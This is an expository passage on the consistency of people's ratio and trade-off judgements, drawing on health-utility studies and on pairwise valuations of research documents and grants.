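Dolan and Tsuchiya conclude that the inference works on average for people who pass the check on order. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the check uses the direct answer. The check excludes people whose direct answers are much too moderate but keeps those whose direct answers are much too extreme. These exclusions pull the direct average towards the extreme, whatever caused the errors. The table fits this account, since the direct averages fell by 3 to 11 people but the products hardly moved.

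Most of the remaining individuals still gave direct answers that didn't match their products. In three of the four groups, about three quarters of them gave a direct answer less extreme than their product, and the averages agree only because a minority gave answers that were more extreme by a larger margin. An inferred figure might therefore be adequate for a population, but it would poorly predict any one of these people's answers.

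Dolan and Tsuchiya also suggest asking about the extreme pair after the intermediate ones. The gap vanished in the second row but was just as large in the fourth, where the order was the same. In that order, one of the intermediate questions still came last.

### A recent test with 2,098 people

Researchers now routinely use the test to check data. Peasgood, De Silva Perera and colleagues (2026), in *Are Health Gains to Children and Adolescents More Important Than Health Gains*, surveyed 2,098 Australians about treating children or adults. Someone who compared 4-year-olds with 40-year-olds also compared 4-year-olds with 14-year-olds, and 14-year-olds with 40-year-olds. The person failed the test if the preference inferred from the last two comparisons reversed the direct answer or differed from it by 20 or more patients out of 100.

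Peasgood and colleagues don't regard failure as a sign of carelessness, and they didn't exclude anyone for it. They give the example of a person who says in all three comparisons that 50 of the preferred group are as good as 100 of the other. Chaining two of these answers implies 25 for the third, so this person fails. But the answers may express a real view that age matters only up to a point.

The rule is lenient in other cases. A chained answer of 2 and a direct answer of 20 would pass, despite a tenfold difference. Anyone who treats all ages equally passes automatically, because chaining two answers of 100 for 100 gives 100 for 100 again. Among people allowed to express no preference, about 27% of answers about an extra two years of life gave neither group priority. A high pass rate in such a survey would therefore be weak evidence that people can judge ratios.

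Online surveys don't seem to be the problem. In *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, Peasgood, Bailey and colleagues (2024) cite a comparison in which web and face-to-face respondents were about equally consistent. Baron and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between interviewees and people who filled in a form.

### Why are direct answers less extreme?

Ubel's team suspected that concerns about fairness caused the mismatch. Some people want every patient to have an equal chance of treatment, and others want to treat the worst-off first, however many people that leaves out. Both principles lead to similar answers for every pair, so multiplying two of the answers doesn't give the third. If someone answers "half" to all three questions, the inferred value is a quarter, but the direct answer is a half.

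Magnitude judgements involve no patients to be fair to, yet they are inconsistent too, which is evidence against fairness as the main cause. Baron and colleagues also asked each trade-off question straight after the matching magnitude question, to encourage people to think of the trade-off as a ratio. Fourteen of the 20 people seemed happy to do so, and nine gave identical answers to both questions. If fairness had caused the inconsistency, this change should have reduced it, but there was a small, non-significant increase.

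Baron and Ubel (2002), in *Types of inconsistency in health-state utility judgments*, studied 114 people online. Half the questions were trade-offs and half asked about differences. In one difference question, people counted the drop from normal health to death as 100 and put a number on the drop from normal health to paralysed legs. The direct ratio was about 1.5 times the product, with no difference between the two kinds of question. Excluding all "equal" answers, which were the most likely to reflect a principle of equal treatment, raised the figure to 1.6.

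This result also limits the encouraging finding from the experiments on likeableness, where people seemed able to judge ratios of differences even when they couldn't judge ratios of the things themselves. Baron and Ubel asked for ratios of differences and named both ends of each difference, but the answers still didn't multiply as consistent ratios should.

Fairness probably plays some part. People gave more "equal" answers in trade-offs than in judgements of differences, and a trade-off between ages is largely a question about fairness. Baron and Ubel argue that trade-off values have to multiply even if they measure what a society values rather than utilities, since otherwise they lead to cycles. Suppose someone says that curing 200 people of one-eye blindness is as good as curing 50 of blindness, and that this is as good as saving 10 lives. Asked directly, the same person says that the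 200 cures are as good as saving 15 lives. If the choice is then between the 200 cures and saving 12 lives, the chain implies that saving the lives is better, while the direct answer implies that the cures are, and wanting to be fair doesn't tell a health service which to choose.

Baron and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, that people distinguish too little between one comparison and the next. People may start from an earlier answer or from the middle of the scale and adjust too little for the new pair. This explanation fits all three kinds of question, but we still can't tell which answer to correct, because the direct answer could be too moderate, the other two could be too extreme, or both.

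People also tend to give high numbers to whatever the question asks them to put a number on. On the rating scale, they rated blindness about three quarters as bad as blindness and deafness together. But when the same people said how many times as bad the combination was, their answers implied that blindness was only about a sixth as bad. Taking the reciprocal of one answer to get the other, as the AHP does, would give a badly wrong result here.

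This habit could explain the failure to multiply in magnitude judgements, since overstating every ratio by a constant factor makes the product more extreme than the direct answer. In ratings and judgements of differences, respondents assign the number to the *smaller* item, so the same habit would make the direct answer more extreme than the product. Baron and colleagues' 60 students and Baron and Ubel's online respondents showed the opposite, so their answers must also have been compressed to some extent.

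Noise makes individual answers differ from the inferred strengths, but the differences should go in both directions and cancel out in an average of logarithms. Noise therefore can't explain why health studies keep finding differences in the same direction.

In at least one setting, multiplying gave the right result on average. Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* summarises an experiment on choices between options that required different amounts of responding. When the researchers measured preference by responses, the results for a third pairing were scattered evenly around the product of the preferences in the other two, but when they measured it by time, only the order of preference was reliable. These preferences came from behaviour, so nobody had to state a ratio, which may be why they didn't show the bias found in the health studies.

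### Adding fails too

Baron and Ubel's questions also tested whether strengths add. If the difference between normal health and death is 100, the difference between normal health and paralysis of the legs plus the difference between paralysis of the legs and death should also be 100. On average, the two came to about 128. Inferring the second difference by subtracting the first from 100 would therefore give too small a figure. If a person rates both at 64, for example, subtraction gives 36 for the second.

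Much of the excess came from people who said that a part was as large as the whole. They did this about 15% of the time when both differences ended in death, and 7% or 8% of the time otherwise. Many seem to feel that saving a life is equally valuable whatever state the person is left in. That implies no difference between paralysis and normal health, though the same people say elsewhere that there is one. Without the "equal" answers, the parts added up to about 111.

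Baron and Ubel gave 68 more people a list of answers that included 99, in case "100" had only meant "closer to 100 than to 90". These people chose 100 even more often than the earlier participants had. This time, no significant excess remained after the researchers dropped the "equal" answers, so treating all life-saving alike may be the main reason adding fails, though it doesn't explain why multiplying fails.

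### Can people learn to be consistent?

Decision analysts usually expect some inconsistency and deal with it by asking people to think again. Baron and colleagues tried this in interviews with 22 people. The interviewer worked out what two of the person's answers implied for the third, explained that an insurer wouldn't know which figure to use, and asked whether the person could make the numbers agree while still reflecting their true opinions. Essentially everyone was willing to try, though not everyone succeeded. The average size of the inconsistency on the logarithmic scale fell from 0.29 to 0.07 for ratings and from 1.06 to 0.46 for trade-offs.

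The revised ratings and trade-offs also agreed better with each other, with the average difference falling from 0.187 to 0.151 on a scale from 0 to 1. This result is more interesting because tidying up each set of answers is unlikely, on its own, to bring the two methods closer together. But the improvement apparently had nothing to do with multiplication. Getting better at multiplying didn't predict it, and it was largest for people whose ratings had come down the most.

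The initial ratings were probably too high. In the first experiment, 19 of 20 people said that losing a second sense is worse than losing the first, which should put blindness less than halfway from normal health to blindness with deafness. But 19 of the 20 then rated it at halfway or above. The interviewer also pointed out such conflicts during training, and this may have brought the ratings down.

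To test how far training carries over, Baron and colleagues randomly varied what 60 students practised. One group checked their ratings for consistency, another checked their magnitude judgements, and a third checked nothing. All the students then answered both kinds of question about new conditions. Those who had started with paralysis moved on to blindness and deafness, and vice versa. The table shows the typical factor by which the direct answer differed from the product, again assuming base-10 logarithms.

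| Training | Ratings before | Ratings after | Magnitudes before | Magnitudes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On ratings | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| On magnitudes | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| None | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Each kind of training worked best on the task it covered. It partly carried over to the other task, and the combined effect was statistically significant (p = 0.03). However, students who had practised only on ratings still misjudged magnitudes by a factor of more than two.

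The students may have improved because they became better at expressing what they thought, or because they learned that the third answer should equal the product of the other two and calculated it. They had all three questions, so they could check their answers against each other. Baron and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the training would improve people's judgements without this check. One could find out by training a group of people and then asking each person about only one side of each triangle, while others in the group answer about the other sides.

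### Valuing research

The gaps in Sempere's study of 15 research documents are much larger than those in the health studies. Misha Yagudin's chain came to 400, compared with a direct answer of 33, and Gavin Leech's two figures for the same ratio were 50,000 and 10.

The discrepancy in Yagudin's answers needs no explanation beyond noise. Moss estimated the standard deviation of each researcher's errors on a natural log scale, and Yagudin's was 0.87. A chain of three answers and a direct answer contain four errors in total, so noise alone should separate the two by a typical factor of about e^(2 × 0.87), or 5.7. The actual factor was 12. Independent errors of this size would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time, and Sempere could choose his example from many loops, which made a large gap easier to find.

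Without the four unusual answers that Moss removed, Leech's error estimate matches Yagudin's. Errors of that size would produce Leech's 5,000-fold gap in only about one in a million loops. At least one of those answers was probably a slip, or came from thinking about the documents in a different way.

In both examples, the longer chain gives the larger figure, as in the health studies. The same is true of the earlier pair of figures from Sempere's application, 5,000 against 1,000. But three examples chosen for illustration aren't enough to establish that longer chains tend to give larger figures. A proper test would compare every direct answer with its chains.

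The fitted values may be good enough for a researcher who only wants a rough scale. The six researchers' values scored 0.70 on Moss's measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, and Moss found this impressive. Agreement between pairs of researchers ranged from 0.40, for Fin Moorhouse and Leech, to 0.91, for Leech and Yagudin. But Moss calculated these scores from the logarithms of the values, and the documents ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Shannon's paper on information theory. Sempere found that, on a typical researcher's figures, the most valuable document was worth 10^7.6 times as much as the least valuable. Over such a range, two researchers can disagree tenfold about most documents and still score well on Moss's measure.

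The estimates for individual documents are very uncertain. Moss's 95% confidence interval for Leech's value for Shannon's paper runs from about 135 to 150,000 times the value of the reference document, a paper on how measures go wrong when people use them as targets. Much of that width comes from the four unusual answers. With the smaller error estimate, the top of the interval would be roughly 20 times the bottom instead of 1,100 times. Combining all six researchers gave an interval from 44 to about 10,700, though Moss suspects that the model's uncertainty estimates are inaccurate.

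One reason for the noise is that the researchers weren't sure what they were valuing. Some asked what "value" referred to, and Sempere says he would specify it next time. Linch Zhang, another of the six, commented that he had little intuition for how much difference a piece of research had made unless he had thought about it deeply, because so much depends on whether particular consequences came about. Leech, however, defended a ratio of about 100 billion between a book and a short wiki page by multiplying the number of readers, the importance of the subject and the number of new ideas, and a direct answer reached that way is itself the result of several inferences.

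Sempere later tried a different check, on nine grants that the funder Open Philanthropy made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI. Participants valued each grant with the pairwise application and then with a tree, in which they compared each group of similar grants with one reference grant, and the reference grants with each other. They gave each value as a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the right figure. In many cases, the same person's two ranges for the same grant didn't overlap.

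The participants then saw their own results side by side, settled on a best guess and discussed the grants for an hour. Afterwards, most of their ranges overlapped. They may have learned from each other's knowledge of the grants, or deferred to whoever sounded most certain. One participant thought that the pairwise comparisons had contributed little to the overlap, and that people had mostly just moved points from one grant to another.
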